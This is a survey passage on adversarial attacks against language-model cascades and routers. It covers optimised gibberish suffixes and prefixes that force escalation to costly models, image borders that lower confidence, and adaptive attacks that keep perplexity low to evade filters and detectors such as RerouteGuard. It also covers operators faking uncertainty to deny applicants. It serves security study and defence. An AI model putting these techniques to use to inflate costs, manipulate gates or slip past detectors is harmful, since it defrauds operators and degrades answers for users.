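At p = 1, the attacker tries to reduce the cascade's cost saving. Sun and colleagues measured the largest increase on SQuAD 2.0 with the Qwen2.5-3B cascade, where the attack raised the share of questions escalated from 42% to 91% and the token cost by 148.9%, from 102 to 255. Sending every question straight to the strong model had a token cost of 277, so the attack cut the cascade's saving from 63% to 8%.

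Running time rose 77%, from 4.6 to 8.2 seconds per question, which was a smaller increase than the index showed. The index multiplies tokens by model size, so it may overstate what an operator would pay. The largest increase in running time was 108.9%, on CommonGen.

The suffix also lowered accuracy on SQuAD 2.0 from 84% to 66%, even though 91% of the questions now reached a model that gets 86.5% right on clean ones. This would suit a saboteur who wants to raise costs and worsen the answers, but not a user trying to get the better model for the price of the cheap one.

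In a three-stage cascade, the attacker can choose which decision module to target. On SQuAD 2.0 at p = 0, accuracy was 12.5% when the attack targeted the first module and 28.5% when it targeted the second. At p = 1, targeting the second module raised token cost more, from 110 to 242, compared with 207 for the first.

### Cascades the attacker hasn't seen

Most attackers don't have a copy of the operator's models, so Sun and colleagues optimised suffixes at p = 0 on one cascade and tried them unchanged on others. Replacing BERT with DistilBERT barely protected the GPT-2 cascade, whose accuracy fell from 79.5% to 28.5%. With ALBERT, another small relative of BERT, it fell only from 75% to 52%. When they changed the small model, accuracy fell from 79.5% to 38% with TinyLlama and from 76.5% to 54.5% with BLOOM.

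Random tokens alone caused an 8.5-point drop in the GPT-2 cascade, but the transfer tests include no random-token baseline. Part of each drop in those tests may therefore come from adding any odd text to the end of a query, especially where the drop is small.

Sun and colleagues conclude that extra stages give attackers more ways in, citing a three-stage cascade that fell from 76.5% to 13%. Their other three-stage results are mixed. One cascade fell only from 78% to 61%. Another fell from 87.5% to 67.5%, a smaller drop than that of the two-stage cascade that the suffixes came from.

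They also built cascades from commercial models that they could access only through paid interfaces. The table shows accuracy before and after the transferred attack.

| Small model → strong model | Cascade | Small model alone | Strong model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo → ChatGPT-4o | 93.5% → 76% | 82.5% → 75% | 94.5% → 87% |
| Grok-3-mini → Claude Opus 4.5 | 94% → 74.5% | 81.5% → 71% | 94% → 88% |
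| Claude 3 Haiku → Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% → 75.5% | 80% → 72% | 92% → 89% |

The drops are much smaller than in the GPT-2 cascade, but these cascades lost two to five times as many points as their strong models did alone. The attack also removed most of the benefit of having a strong model. Under attack, the cascade with GPT-3.5 Turbo was one point more accurate than GPT-3.5 Turbo alone and cost about 50% more to run.

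According to the paper's text, the attack raised costs in these cascades too, but its figures show average costs falling by 15% to 45%. An attack at p = 0 should lower costs, because more queries stop at the cheap model. The cascades were also not entirely closed to the attacker, because their decision modules were still BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2, types that anyone can download and practise on. An operator with a private module of a different kind might do better, though these tests can't show how much.

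Sun and colleagues replaced the gradient search with a genetic algorithm for attackers who can send queries but can't see gradients. The algorithm keeps and recombines the suffixes that work best. This version was somewhat weaker than the gradient search but still effective on three datasets. It assumes that the attacker can query the individual models or see some of the routing signals, which a customer of a finished service usually can't do.

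No independent group appears to have repeated these experiments. The closest support comes from Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, who attacked models that answer questions about images. They made small changes to the image that altered the confidence score without changing a single character of the answer. They set the gate to accept 10% of wrong answers on clean images, and under attack it accepted up to 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. In one test, accuracy among accepted answers fell from 74.4% to 18.2%. The attack was white-box, and in this worst case the attacker knew which answers were right. Like Galil and El-Yaniv's attack on image classifiers, it isolates the effect on the gate, which Sun and colleagues could not do because their suffixes changed both the score and the answer.

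Sun and colleagues describe their work as the first study of targeted attacks on language model cascades, but that is true at most for joint attacks on the answer and the gate. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) had already attacked the component that allocates queries among models and experts, and other work had attacked routers. A month after Sun and colleagues' paper, *Forced Deferral* (2026) used a border around images to make a cascade send more queries to its strong model.

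### What filters stop, and what they cost

The suffixes look like gibberish, with fragments of words and code run together, so they might be easy to filter out. Sun and colleagues tried three filters on the gold headlines. One flags text to which a language model assigns low probability, one uses hand-written patterns to find odd characters, and one measures the average number of characters per token, which is low when the text breaks into unusual pieces. When a filter flags an input, it deletes some of the last words.

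At p = 0, the unprotected cascade got 23% right. Accuracy recovered to 42% with the improbability filter, 50% with the pattern filter and 41.5% with the characters-per-token filter, all well short of the original 78%.

Stricter filter settings stop more attacks but also affect more legitimate queries. The figures below are for each filter's strictest setting, and the range covers different values of p.

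| Filter | Attacks stopped | Benign inputs wrongly hit |
|---|---|---|
| Improbable text | 59–62.5% | 24.8% |
| Odd characters | 22–26.5% | 6.5% |
| Characters per token | 76.5–81% | 45.5% |

The pattern filter stopped the fewest attacks here, yet it recovered the most accuracy in the other test. The paper doesn't explain why, but the other filters may have deleted words the cascade needed. The strictest setting removes the last twelve words of a flagged input, and some headlines in the test are shorter than that.

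When attacks are rare, the characters-per-token filter damages more ordinary queries for each attack it stops. Suppose the support desk received 200 hostile queries along with its 10,000 ordinary ones. The filter would stop about 160 of the hostile queries and damage about 4,550 of the ordinary ones, or 28 for each attack stopped. At its loosest setting, it would stop about 64 and damage about 1,470, which is a slightly better ratio, but it would miss about two thirds of the attacks.

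Sun and colleagues also tried to break the suffix's effect by adding random noise to its internal representation. This raised accuracy on the gold headlines only from 23% to 29%, even though they knew which tokens the attack had added, and a real operator wouldn't.

The paper reports no adaptive attacks, in which suffixes are optimised to get past the filters. An attacker who knew about the characters-per-token filter could restrict the search to ordinary long words. That would probably weaken the suffix, but it would also make the filter's 80% an overestimate.

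## How is escalation forced, and who gains?

Suppose the weak model in a cascade costs 1 unit per query and the strong model costs 25. Every query goes through the weak model, and the gate defers 30% of them to the strong model, so the mean cost is 1 + 0.3 × 25 = 8.5 units, about a third of the cost of using the strong model alone. If an attacker made the gate defer every query, the mean cost would rise to 26 units, one more than using the strong model alone.

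The more a cascade saves, the more an attacker can multiply its cost. If a query costs 1 unit on the weak model and 25 on the strong one, a cascade with a 10% deferral rate has a mean cost of 3.5 units per query, and forcing every query to the strong model multiplies that by 7.4. At a 30% rate, the multiplier is 3.1. A router runs only one model per query, so at a 30% rate an attack raises its mean cost from 8.2 units to 25.

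### Arbitrage and sabotage

Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025), in *Rerouting LLM Routers*, distinguish two motives for forcing escalation. One is arbitrage, in which a user gets the strong model at the weak model's price. If an application charges X per query and direct access to the strong model costs Y, each forced escalation saves the user Y − X.

Suppose the operator of the cascade above charges 10 units per query and makes a profit of 1.5 units on an ordinary query. A user who forces escalation pays 10 units for an answer that would cost 25 elsewhere, and the operator loses 16, which cancels the profit on about 11 ordinary queries. Once such users send about 9% of the traffic, the operator makes no profit.

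A saboteur wants to raise the operator's bill and has no use for the answer, so the attack is easier because the query can be nonsense. A saboteur can also raise the bill without manipulating the gate. *Chatter Attack* (2026) describes an attack that makes a model write as much text as possible, and names malicious users and business competitors as the likely attackers.

The attacker may not be the person who types the query. *RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) assumes a middleman who intercepts ordinary users' queries and adds text that changes the routing. The users may get better answers, so they have little reason to complain.

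*Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) describes a slower risk. Some operators retrain their routers on the outcomes of past queries, so an attacker who can inject many queries and see which model answers them might be able to bias the next version.

### Early-exit networks

Attacks of this kind are older than language model cascades. An early-exit network works like a cascade inside a single model. It is an image classifier with small extra classifiers attached to its inner layers. If one of these is confident enough, the network outputs its label and skips the remaining layers, so easy images take less computation than hard ones.

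*A Panda?* (Hong, Kaya and colleagues, 2020) defines a score called efficacy for how well an early-exit network uses its exits. It is close to 1 if most images leave very early and 0 if none do. The paper first tests ordinary attacks, which change an image slightly to cause a wrong label. One of these cut the accuracy of a ResNet-56 network from 87% to 1%, but raised efficacy from 0.52 to 0.82. The early classifiers were confidently wrong, so the images left sooner and the network did less computation.

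Their own attack, DeepSloth, changes the image so that every early classifier gives all labels about the same probability. Equal probabilities have the lowest possible confidence and the highest possible entropy (a measure of how spread out the probabilities are), so the attack works whether the network uses confidence or entropy to decide when to stop. With changes of at most 0.03 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, it reduced efficacy by 90–100%.

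The delay was worst when the early layers ran on a small device and the rest ran in the cloud. The attack then made answers take 1.5 to 5 times as long, because images that would have stayed on the device had to cross the network. A single change that the attacker could reuse on every image cut efficacy by 5–45%. Hong and colleagues also tried adversarial training (training the network on attacked images), but it gave only limited protection.

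### One prefix for every query

Shafran and colleagues extended the question to language models. They use the term control plane, borrowed from computer networking, for software that decides which models to call. A control plane has integrity if hostile queries can't subvert those decisions. The operator sets a policy, for example that at most a fraction ε of queries may go to the strong model, and the attacker succeeds by sending queries that make the system violate it. This differs from an ordinary attack on a classifier because the attacker wants to change which model runs and, in arbitrage, to keep the answer correct.

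An operator can break such a policy without any attacker. Shafran and colleagues first set their routers' thresholds using users' questions from a public chatbot site, aiming to send half of those questions to the strong model. The same thresholds sent about 98% of school mathematics problems and multiple-choice exam questions to the strong model, so they set separate thresholds for each of their three test sets.

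They attacked four open routers. The first compares the query with past queries for which people had judged the models' answers. The second uses matrix factorization to learn a score for each pairing of model and query. The third is a BERT classifier, and the fourth is a Llama model trained to rate a query's difficulty from 1 to 5.

The attack puts ten tokens in front of the query. To find them, the attacker changes one token at a time and keeps the change that most raises the router's score. The search doesn't use any real question, so the attacker can use the same prefix with any query. Finding a prefix took about half an hour on a single GPU for the slowest router and a few minutes for the others.

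The table gives the upgrade rate, the share of queries bound for the weak model that the prefix moved to the strong one. Each figure is an average over ten prefixes.

| Router | Open-ended questions (MT-Bench) | Exam questions (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to past queries | 100% | 90% | 98% |
| Matrix factorization | 100% | 78% | 100% |
| BERT classifier | 100% | 100% | 100% |
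| Llama difficulty rating | 73% | 95% | 94% |

The prefix never moved a query from the strong model to the weak one, so an attacker can add it to every query without guessing which ones need it. Zhang and colleagues later ran the same method with GPT-4o as the strong model and got upgrade rates of 86% to 99% on the mathematics problems, so the result doesn't depend on one group's experiments.

### What the attacker gets for it

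Arbitrage is worthwhile only if the strong model is noticeably better and the prefix doesn't confuse it. When Shafran and colleagues used GPT-4 as the strong model and Mixtral 8x7B as the weak one, accuracy on the mathematics problems rose from 62–68% to 85–90%, depending on the router. On the exam questions it rose from 76–78% to 81–84%, and scores on the open-ended questions hardly changed. In some answers, the model remarked on a jumble of characters at the start of the query but still answered the question.

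With a cheaper pair of open models, the strong one got 66% of the exam questions right and the weak one got 64%, so escalating those questions could gain almost nothing. On mathematics, accuracy rose from 44–50% to 63–67%. Shafran and colleagues credit the stronger model, but they also report that it got only 57% right by itself, so part of the rise must have another cause, perhaps a difference in the questions sampled.

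A saboteur doesn't need a gap in quality, only a gap in price.

### Routers the attacker hasn't seen

Prefixes found using one router also worked on others, though less reliably. Across all pairs of the four open routers, the average upgrade rate was 70%, compared with 94% for an attack on the known router. Lengthening the prefix to 20 tokens raised the average to 81%. The matrix factorization router was the most resistant on exam questions, where prefixes made for the Llama router and tailored to each question upgraded only 11% of questions.

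Shafran and colleagues then tried the 40 prefixes from their open routers, unchanged, on commercial services, using the 72 open-ended questions.

| Service | Share sent to the strong model before | Effect of the prefixes |
|---|---|---|
| Unify | 49% | Upgraded 79–91% of the rest; cost up from $0.13 to $0.21–0.23 |
| NotDiamond | 82% | Upgraded 15–21% of the rest |
| OpenRouter | 4% | 9 of 40 prefixes sent everything to GPT-4o; cost up from $0.03 to $0.25 |

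NotDiamond looks the most robust, though it was already sending 80% of queries to the strong, expensive model and so had less saving to lose. It held up about as well when the experimenters changed the strong model. In that setup it sent only 54% of queries there before the attack, and 13–16% of the rest were upgraded. On OpenRouter, the other 31 prefixes had no effect, but an attacker can try all 40 and keep one that works.

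The tests excluded a fourth service, Martian, because it appeared to ignore the list of models the user gave it. The tests date from late 2024, and these products have probably changed since.

### Why asking doesn't work

An attacker might write in the query that the question is hard and needs the best model. Shafran and colleagues tried four such instructions, two they wrote themselves and two written by chatbots. All four upgraded every open-ended question against the similarity router. One of the chatbot-written instructions also upgraded 98–100% of questions against the BERT router on all three test sets.

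Most of the other combinations failed, and some backfired. None of the instructions made the matrix factorization router upgrade a single query. On the mathematics problems, all four made it send every query to the weak model, including those it had previously sent to the strong one.

Shafran and colleagues take this as a sign that attacking a router differs from attacking a chatbot. A chatbot follows instructions in its input, while a router only computes a score from the text. A request in plain English may well resemble the easy questions in the router's training data.

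Zhang and colleagues tested a readable attack that makes queries resemble questions routers rate as hard. They gave GPT-4o a collection of such questions, asked it to summarize what the questions had in common, and put the summary in front of each query. This needs no access to the target router. On the mathematics problems, the summaries caused the BERT router to upgrade 90% of queries, the similarity router 79%, the matrix factorization router 63% and the Llama router 41%.

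The Llama router computes its rating from a set of numbers that represent each query. In this internal representation, easy questions with an attack prefix lay close to genuinely hard questions and far from easy ones without the prefix.

Almost any odd text tends to push a query to the strong model, which raises the operator's costs. Adding ten random tokens upgraded between 6% and 97% of queries, depending on the router and test set. The reverse attack, which saves the operator money by steering queries to the weak model, is harder. Zhang and colleagues found that it succeeded less than 60% of the time in most cases. Against the Llama router, some prefixes built to lower its score raised the score instead, and the weak model's share of exam questions fell from 50% to 32.5%.

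### Filtering out the prefixes

The prefixes look like gibberish, so Shafran and colleagues tried a perplexity filter, which flags improbable text. For the similarity router and the mathematics problems, it caught 97% of the attacked queries and wrongly flagged 3% of normal ones.

Then they tested an adaptive attack, which the study of suffixes against cascades had not done. The new search still raised the router's score while keeping the prefix's perplexity near that of normal queries. At the same threshold, the filter caught none of the attacked queries. However, keeping perplexity low reduced the upgrade rate from 98% to 70% for that router and test set, and from 100% to 66% for the BERT router on exam questions.

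Two other defences add a model call to every query, which reduces the savings from routing. An operator could ask a good language model whether each query looks natural, or have one paraphrase every query before routing. Paraphrasing can also make the final answer worse.

The operator could instead watch for users whose queries reach the strong model unusually often, and set a separate threshold for each user. This targets arbitrage, which is profitable only through repeated escalation. But some users do have hard questions, the system has no history for a new user, and an attacker can open a new account for each query.

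Having several routers vote doesn't help. When Zhang and colleagues combined the four open routers, at least 99% of the attacks still succeeded, because the same prefixes work against all four.

### A detector that compares queries

Zhang and colleagues built a detector, RerouteGuard, that inspects each query before the router does. They trained a small language model on pairs of queries to tell whether the two are the same kind, both normal or both attacked. Some pairs consisted of a question and the same question with an attack prefix, to teach the model what the prefix adds. The detector compares each new query with four normal ones and blocks it if the model finds a mismatch in more than half of the comparisons.

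The detector was more accurate when it compared pairs of queries. A version that judged single queries did well on open-ended questions but flagged more than 85% of normal exam and mathematics questions as attacks. The paired version was right 99–100% of the time on all the test sets, including types of question absent from its training data. It takes 0.009 seconds per decision and reduced the attacks' success rate from 86–100% to zero.

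Those attacks used prefixes that were new to the detector, but Zhang and colleagues generated them with the same three methods as the training examples. The near-perfect scores are therefore little evidence of how well the detector would catch prefixes made with a fourth method. The false alarm rate is also uncertain, since the paper gives an average below 2.5% in one place and below 4% in another. On genuinely hard questions, which resemble attacks most, the detector was right 96% of the time.

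Suppose a router with the prices above receives 10,000 ordinary queries and 200 hostile ones. The hostile queries add about 3,400 units to a bill of 82,000, or 4%. If the operator refused every flagged query, a false alarm rate of 2.5% would mean refusing 250 ordinary queries to save that money. Shafran and colleagues mention the gentler option of sending flagged queries to the weak model. The arbitrageur then gains nothing, and an honest user with a hard question still gets an answer.

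Zhang and colleagues also tried adaptive attacks. An attacker who could see only the detector's output never evaded it and fooled the router at the same time. An attacker with full access succeeded on 26–32% of queries, down from 86–99% without the detector. But someone with a copy of both models can check queries in private and send only those that pass.

It is hard to tell how demanding the tests were, because they used only one setting for the balance between fooling the router and fooling the detector. The formula for the full-access attack, as printed, also rewards the attacker for being detected, which is presumably a misprint.

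### Lowering confidence without spoiling the question

A cascade is harder to exploit for arbitrage than a router. Its gate uses the confidence score of the weak model's answer, so the attacker has to lower that score while keeping the question readable for the strong model. The suffixes in the previous section raised the cost of a text cascade but also made its answers worse. *Forced Deferral*, from June 2026, solves this problem for models that answer questions about images.

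The attacker in this study can read the weak model's output probabilities, for instance because the model is open, but doesn't know which confidence score or threshold the operator uses. Most scores are high when the model puts nearly all its probability on one token at each step. The attack therefore spreads out the token probabilities instead of targeting a particular score.

An attacker can spread the weak model's probabilities by maximizing entropy, which pushes the model toward giving every token in its vocabulary the same probability. DeepSloth did the equivalent with image labels. But this discards the information about which answers were plausible. The strong model receives the same altered image, and an alteration that destroys the image's meaning for the weak model may also destroy it for the strong one.

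The attack instead aims at a flattened copy of the weak model's normal output. It makes this copy by temperature scaling, with a constant T greater than 1:

q = softmax(z / T),

where z is the list of raw scores on the unaltered image. This is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. Suppose the model gives four options probabilities of 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. With T = 3 they become 0.51, 0.21, 0.17 and 0.11. Confidence drops sharply, but the order of the options stays the same. The attacker then adjusts the image until the weak model's probabilities, at each token of its original answer, are as close as possible to the flattened ones.

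An ablation that changed one part of the attack at a time shows how much the choice of target matters. It used a cascade of two Google Gemma models, with a gate that defers 10% of normal queries. Without an attack, the cascade's accuracy on MMBench, a set of questions about images, was 74.4%. The flattened target raised it to 89.7%, but the maximum-entropy target lowered it to 72.6%, which left the attacker worse off than with no attack. These accuracy figures don't show whether maximum entropy failed to trigger deferral or made the question harder for the strong model.

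### The border

The attack shrinks the picture slightly, leaves it otherwise unchanged, and surrounds it with a patterned border 16 pixels wide, which takes up about 14% of the final image. The attacker computes the pattern once and can then use it around any picture.

In the same ablation, noise spread over the whole image gave 86.3% accuracy, compared with 89.7% for the border. A 32-pixel border gave 87.2%, probably because the picture inside has to be smaller.

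The border lowered all three confidence scores that *Forced Deferral* tested. The table shows their averages on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with images, for the weak models in two cascades.

| Confidence score | Gemma4-E2B | Qwen3-VL-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the chosen option | 0.87 → 0.04 | 0.73 → 0.09 |
| Inverse perplexity of the whole response | 0.86 → 0.49 | 0.80 → 0.59 |
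| Word overlap among five sampled responses | 0.55 → 0.30 | 0.48 → 0.24 |

The last row understates the change because the overlap score includes each response's comparison with itself. Even if the five responses had no words in common, the score would be 0.2, so 0.24 is close to the minimum.

The drop in the first row is so large that it might reveal the attack. The weak model outputs its most probable token, which would have a probability of at least 0.25 if all the probability were on the four answer options. An average of 0.04 means the model has spread its probability over dozens of tokens, most of which can't be answers. An operator could treat such extreme uncertainty as suspicious instead of as a reason to pay for the strong model. The paper doesn't test this, and an attacker who expected it could aim for a smaller drop.

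With the border in place, nearly every query reached the strong model, even when the gate normally deferred few. Blurring the image hardly changed the deferral rate. Adding an instruction to the question telling the model to reconsider its answer raised the rate only moderately.

### What the user gains

The extra deferrals gave the attacker better answers. The table shows the accuracy of cascades that defer 10% of normal queries. The strong model is from the same family as the weak one in the third column and from the other family in the fourth.

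| Weak model and test set | No attack | Attack, same family | Attack, other family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, MMBench | 74.4% | 89.7% | 88.0% |
| Gemma, MMMU | 40.2% | 55.1% | 59.1% |
| Gemma, ScienceQA | 74.8% | 87.3% | 95.6% |
| Qwen, MMBench | 80.2% | 88.9% | 90.6% |
| Qwen, MMMU | 42.0% | 59.7% | 56.7% |
| Qwen, ScienceQA | 88.4% | 94.9% | 87.6% |

*Forced Deferral* claims an improvement in every cross-family case, but in the last row the user would have done slightly better without the attack. In the other eleven comparisons, the gain is about 7 to 21 percentage points. At the prices used above, the operator would pay 26 units instead of 3.5 for each of these queries.

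The MMBench results come from only 117 test questions, so the difference between 89.7% and 88.0% is two questions. The other test sets are much larger, with 910 questions in MMMU and 2,017 in ScienceQA. All the tasks are multiple choice, and the model answers with an option letter and a short explanation, so the results don't measure how well a border would work on open-ended requests or in a long conversation.

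A border computed on MMBench also caused almost complete deferral on the other two test sets. These transfer tests changed the questions or the strong model but always used the weak model on which the attacker had computed the border, so an operator whose weak model is private might be safer than the results suggest.

Three simple defences failed. Reducing the number of colours had little effect, and random noise weakened the attack only when the gate normally deferred few queries. JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, worked best but didn't restore the normal deferral rate. The experimenters didn't try cropping the outer edge of each image, which would remove this border but also cut into honest users' pictures. An attacker who knew about the cropping could move the pattern inward.

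### When the operator fakes the uncertainty

An operator can also force escalation or abstention on its own customers. If a lender uses the Mirage training method against a group of applicants, those applicants face long reviews or burdensome demands for documents. Many give up, so the regulator sees few outright refusals.

For applicants outside the chosen group, Mirage trains the model in the usual way. Inside it, *Confidential Guardian* gives the model a different target, in which the right label has probability

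ε + (1 − ε)/C

and every other label has (1 − ε)/C, where C is the number of labels and ε is a small number that the lender chooses. With two labels and ε = 0.1, the right one gets 0.55 and the wrong one 0.45. A gate with a threshold of 0.8 would defer every applicant in the group, even if the model were right about nearly all of them. The flattened target in the border attack works similarly, since it also lowers the top probability and leaves the top answer in place.

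An auditor needs evidence other than overall accuracy. Requiring the lender to prove that each confidence score came from its model isn't enough, because the lender can build false uncertainty into the model itself. *Confidential Guardian* shows that, given almost any ordinary network, a lender can add neurons that detect a chosen range of inputs and shift the raw scores there, while every other output stays exactly the same. An honest proof of the model's output would then confirm the false score. Proving that the lender trained the model properly would solve this, but the known methods are practical only for simple models.

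The proposed audit uses calibration instead. The auditor runs the model on a reference dataset with known answers and compares confidence with accuracy. If a group of applicants gets confidence scores near 0.55 but the model is correct for 95% of them, the 40-point gap is a sign of manipulation. The lender can keep its model private by supplying a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without disclosing anything else. The proof shows that the lender's actual model produced the scores and that the calibration error is below a public limit.

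The audit needs the proof to stop the lender from making up well-calibrated scores for the auditor, and it needs the calibration test because the proof alone would certify a rigged model.

A single average over the dataset could hide the gap. If the targeted group makes up 5% of the reference data, its 40-point gap adds only 2 points to the average calibration error, and many models that haven't been manipulated would have a larger error than that. The auditor has to check each band of confidence separately, using reference data that includes people from the targeted group. A lender who could influence the choice of data could keep them out, and Rabanser tests in his thesis what happens as more of the group's records are missing.

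A poor calibration result doesn't prove intent, since an honest lender's model can also be badly calibrated. A lender could also pass the calibration test by making the model truly bad at judging the group, so that its low confidence is justified. An auditor therefore also needs to test the model's accuracy on the same group, which would reveal the poor performance.

The audit also doesn't protect against outsiders. A model that passes on normal data can still give a low confidence score when a user adds a prefix or a border, because the manipulation is in the input, not the model. Filters and detectors that protect an operator from its users likewise don't protect a customer whose operator wants the score to be low.

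## Are some confidence signals harder to manipulate?

Some confidence signals are harder to manipulate than others, but the harder ones tend to change little in response to anything, even the model's mistakes. This helps an attacker who wants the pipeline to release a wrong answer.

*Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 ways of computing a confidence score. The table lists the main kinds and what an attacker has to achieve against each.

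| Signal | To release a wrong answer | To force escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Pile probability on the wrong answer | Spread probability over many tokens |
| Stated confidence | Get the model to write a high number | Get it to write a low one |
| Agreement between samples | Make most samples give the same wrong answer | Make the samples differ |
| Semantic entropy | Make most samples share one wrong meaning | Make their meanings differ |
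| The model's own estimate that its answer is true | Make the model endorse the error | Make it doubt a right answer |
| Probe on internal activations | Make a wrong answer look like a right one inside the network | The reverse |

A probe is a small classifier that an operator trains on a model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. An attacker can't practise on the probe without access to the activations, but the attacker's text still helps determine them.

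### Agreement and semantic entropy

*Do I Really Know?* (2026) describes a typical agreement gate. The model answers once with no randomness, then several more times with normal randomness. The gate releases the first answer if at least half of the others support it.

Suppose the gate draws ten samples and releases an answer if at least five agree on it, and an attacker has made a wrong answer the model's most likely one. If each sample has a 30% chance of giving that answer, the gate releases it about 15% of the time. This rises to 62% at a 50% chance and 95% at 70%. So, as with a threshold on probability, the attacker has to raise the wrong answer's probability further than it takes to change the model's answer to get it released reliably.

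In the simplest case, where the answer is a single label and the model doesn't reason first, agreement between samples is the same signal as token probability. The samples are drawn from the same probabilities used to compute the softmax response, so with enough samples, the share that agree is close to the softmax response. An attack that raises one therefore raises the other.

Longer answers need a way to ignore differences in wording. Semantic entropy, as *HalluScan* (2026) defines it, puts two samples in the same group if each implies the other, according to a language model trained to judge this. If p_k is the share of samples in group k, the semantic entropy is

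H = −Σ p_k log p_k.

Semantic entropy is 0 when ten samples all have the same meaning and 2.30, the maximum, when all ten have different meanings. A split of nine to one gives 0.33. The formula uses only the sizes of the groups, so an attack that replaces nine right answers and one wrong one with nine wrong answers that share a meaning and one right one leaves the score at 0.33.

Whether an attack raises agreement among sampled answers depends on its objective. *SECA* (2025) rewrites a question, keeping its meaning, to make one chosen wrong answer more probable, so a successful attack should also raise agreement. *The Illusionist's Prompt* (2025) rephrases questions to cause factual errors of any kind. This raises semantic entropy, so a gate that uses semantic entropy would catch more of those errors. An attacker could also use the same rephrasing to force escalation.

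An attacker may need to change a question very little to get a wrong answer. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compared several attacks of this kind, and the most successful on most models added at most three tokens to the question, often only one or two. It measured accuracy rather than confidence, so it doesn't show how many of the errors would have passed a confidence gate.

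Even without an attacker, agreement between samples misses errors that the model makes every time, as *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) points out. Recent models usually give similar answers when asked the same question again. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) put 270 users' questions to five models ten times each. GPT 5.5 gave consistent answers to 97.0% of them, Claude 4.7 to 92.2% and Qwen 3, the least consistent, to 89.6%. The test for consistency was fairly loose, but a gate that used it would release almost everything, so an attacker would only need to cause a wrong answer.

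### Lowering stated confidence

The most thorough attacks on stated confidence come from Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*. Their attacker sees only the model's text, including its stated confidence, and edits the input to lower that confidence. The edited input must stay at least 80% similar to the original, as measured by a sentence-similarity model.

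They attacked the user's question, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and the demonstration, a worked example that shows the model how to answer. They also asked for confidence in four ways:

- The model gives an answer and a number directly.
- It reasons step by step first.
- It gives a number for each step, and the score is the geometric mean of all the numbers.
- It answers three times with some randomness, and the score is the average.

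The questions came from MedMCQA (medical entrance exams), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and StrategyQA (true-or-false questions that need several facts). The main models, Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, answered 200 questions from each set.

The table gives average results for one of the four editing attacks, which swaps, deletes or replaces words.

| Text under attack | Mean fall in confidence | Questions with lower confidence | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed |
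|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's question | 7.6 points | 42.5% | 42.0% | 74.0% |
| System prompt | 11.2 points | 43.0% | 46.0% | 68.3% |
| Demonstration | 9.0 points | 43.3% | 54.6% | 80.2% |

The first row covers all four ways of asking, but the other two rows cover only the first two ways, which were the most robust. The system prompt is therefore more vulnerable than it appears in the table, though it is harder for a customer to reach.

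Confidence was most open to manipulation when the model gave a number at each step. GPT-3.5's mean confidence on the true-or-false questions fell from 85.5% to 66.9% with this method, but by only about one point when it gave a number directly. One doubtful step can lower the whole score. For example, steps scored at 90%, 90%, 90% and 30% have a geometric mean of 68%.

Obadinma and Zhu also built triggers, strings of 20 words that they added to the system prompt and could reuse with any question. They used a genetic algorithm to assemble the triggers from a list of words about uncertainty. The triggers lowered mean confidence by up to 29.5 points, which is the source of the paper's headline figure of 30%. The average drop was much smaller, 10.3 points for Llama-3-8B and 1.6 for GPT-3.5. Word edits to the system prompt caused a larger drop than the headline figure, cutting Llama-3-8B's mean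 confidence on StrategyQA from 92.4% to 51.8%.

The other headline result, that up to 100% of originally correct answers changed, needs more caution. One 100% result comes from a test in which typos changed every right answer that Llama-3-8B had reached on TruthfulQA by reasoning step by step. Judging by the paper's percentages, the model had only seven right answers out of 200 on that test. The MedMCQA result is stronger evidence, because word edits to the demonstration changed all of about 50 right answers.

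In a cascade, a changed answer from the small model doesn't matter much if the question still goes to the strong model. But the attack stops as soon as the answer changes, even if the confidence is still high, so in some of its successes the cascade would return the small model's wrong answer instead of escalating.

### Defences that failed

Obadinma and Zhu tested defences against a second kind of trigger, a readable sentence that GPT-4 helped to write. The first defence had a model paraphrase the input before answering. Paraphrasing medical questions with the trigger attached left Llama-3-8B's mean confidence 34.5 points below its original level. Without paraphrasing, the trigger lowered that model's mean confidence by at most 13.6 points in any test. Paraphrasing also changed confidence on queries that carried no trigger. On StrategyQA it raised mean confidence by 24.8 points, which would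 let more answers pass a confidence gate unchecked.

SmoothLLM, which randomly changes characters in the input, altered the stated confidence on more than 70% of ordinary questions in every test. A filter for improbable text and LLM-Guard, a commercial-style scanner, missed most of the successful attacks.

The experiment also tested asking for the confidence score in a separate step, without telling the model that the answer was its own. This is a reasonable idea, since *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) finds that instruction-tuned models are overconfident when they judge their own answers. But it did little to protect the score, and Llama-3-8B was less robust than when it gave its answer and score together.

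These models are old. Attacks on two larger models, Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o, lowered mean confidence by about 4 to 7 points, but Meta and OpenAI have since replaced both. No one seems to have published a comparable attack on the stated confidence of 2026's leading models, so these figures may not apply to a gate built today.

### Raising confidence in a wrong answer

All of those attacks lower confidence. Obadinma and Zhu say that attacks can also raise confidence but have less room to do so, because the models are already so confident.

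Their own results suggest that an attacker may not need to raise stated confidence. On a set of film reviews that other researchers had altered to cause misclassification, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 100% to 86%, but its mean stated confidence fell only from 92.7% to 90.4%. When the experimenters deleted most of the words in a question, mean confidence changed by less than 15 points. A gate would be unlikely to detect either change.

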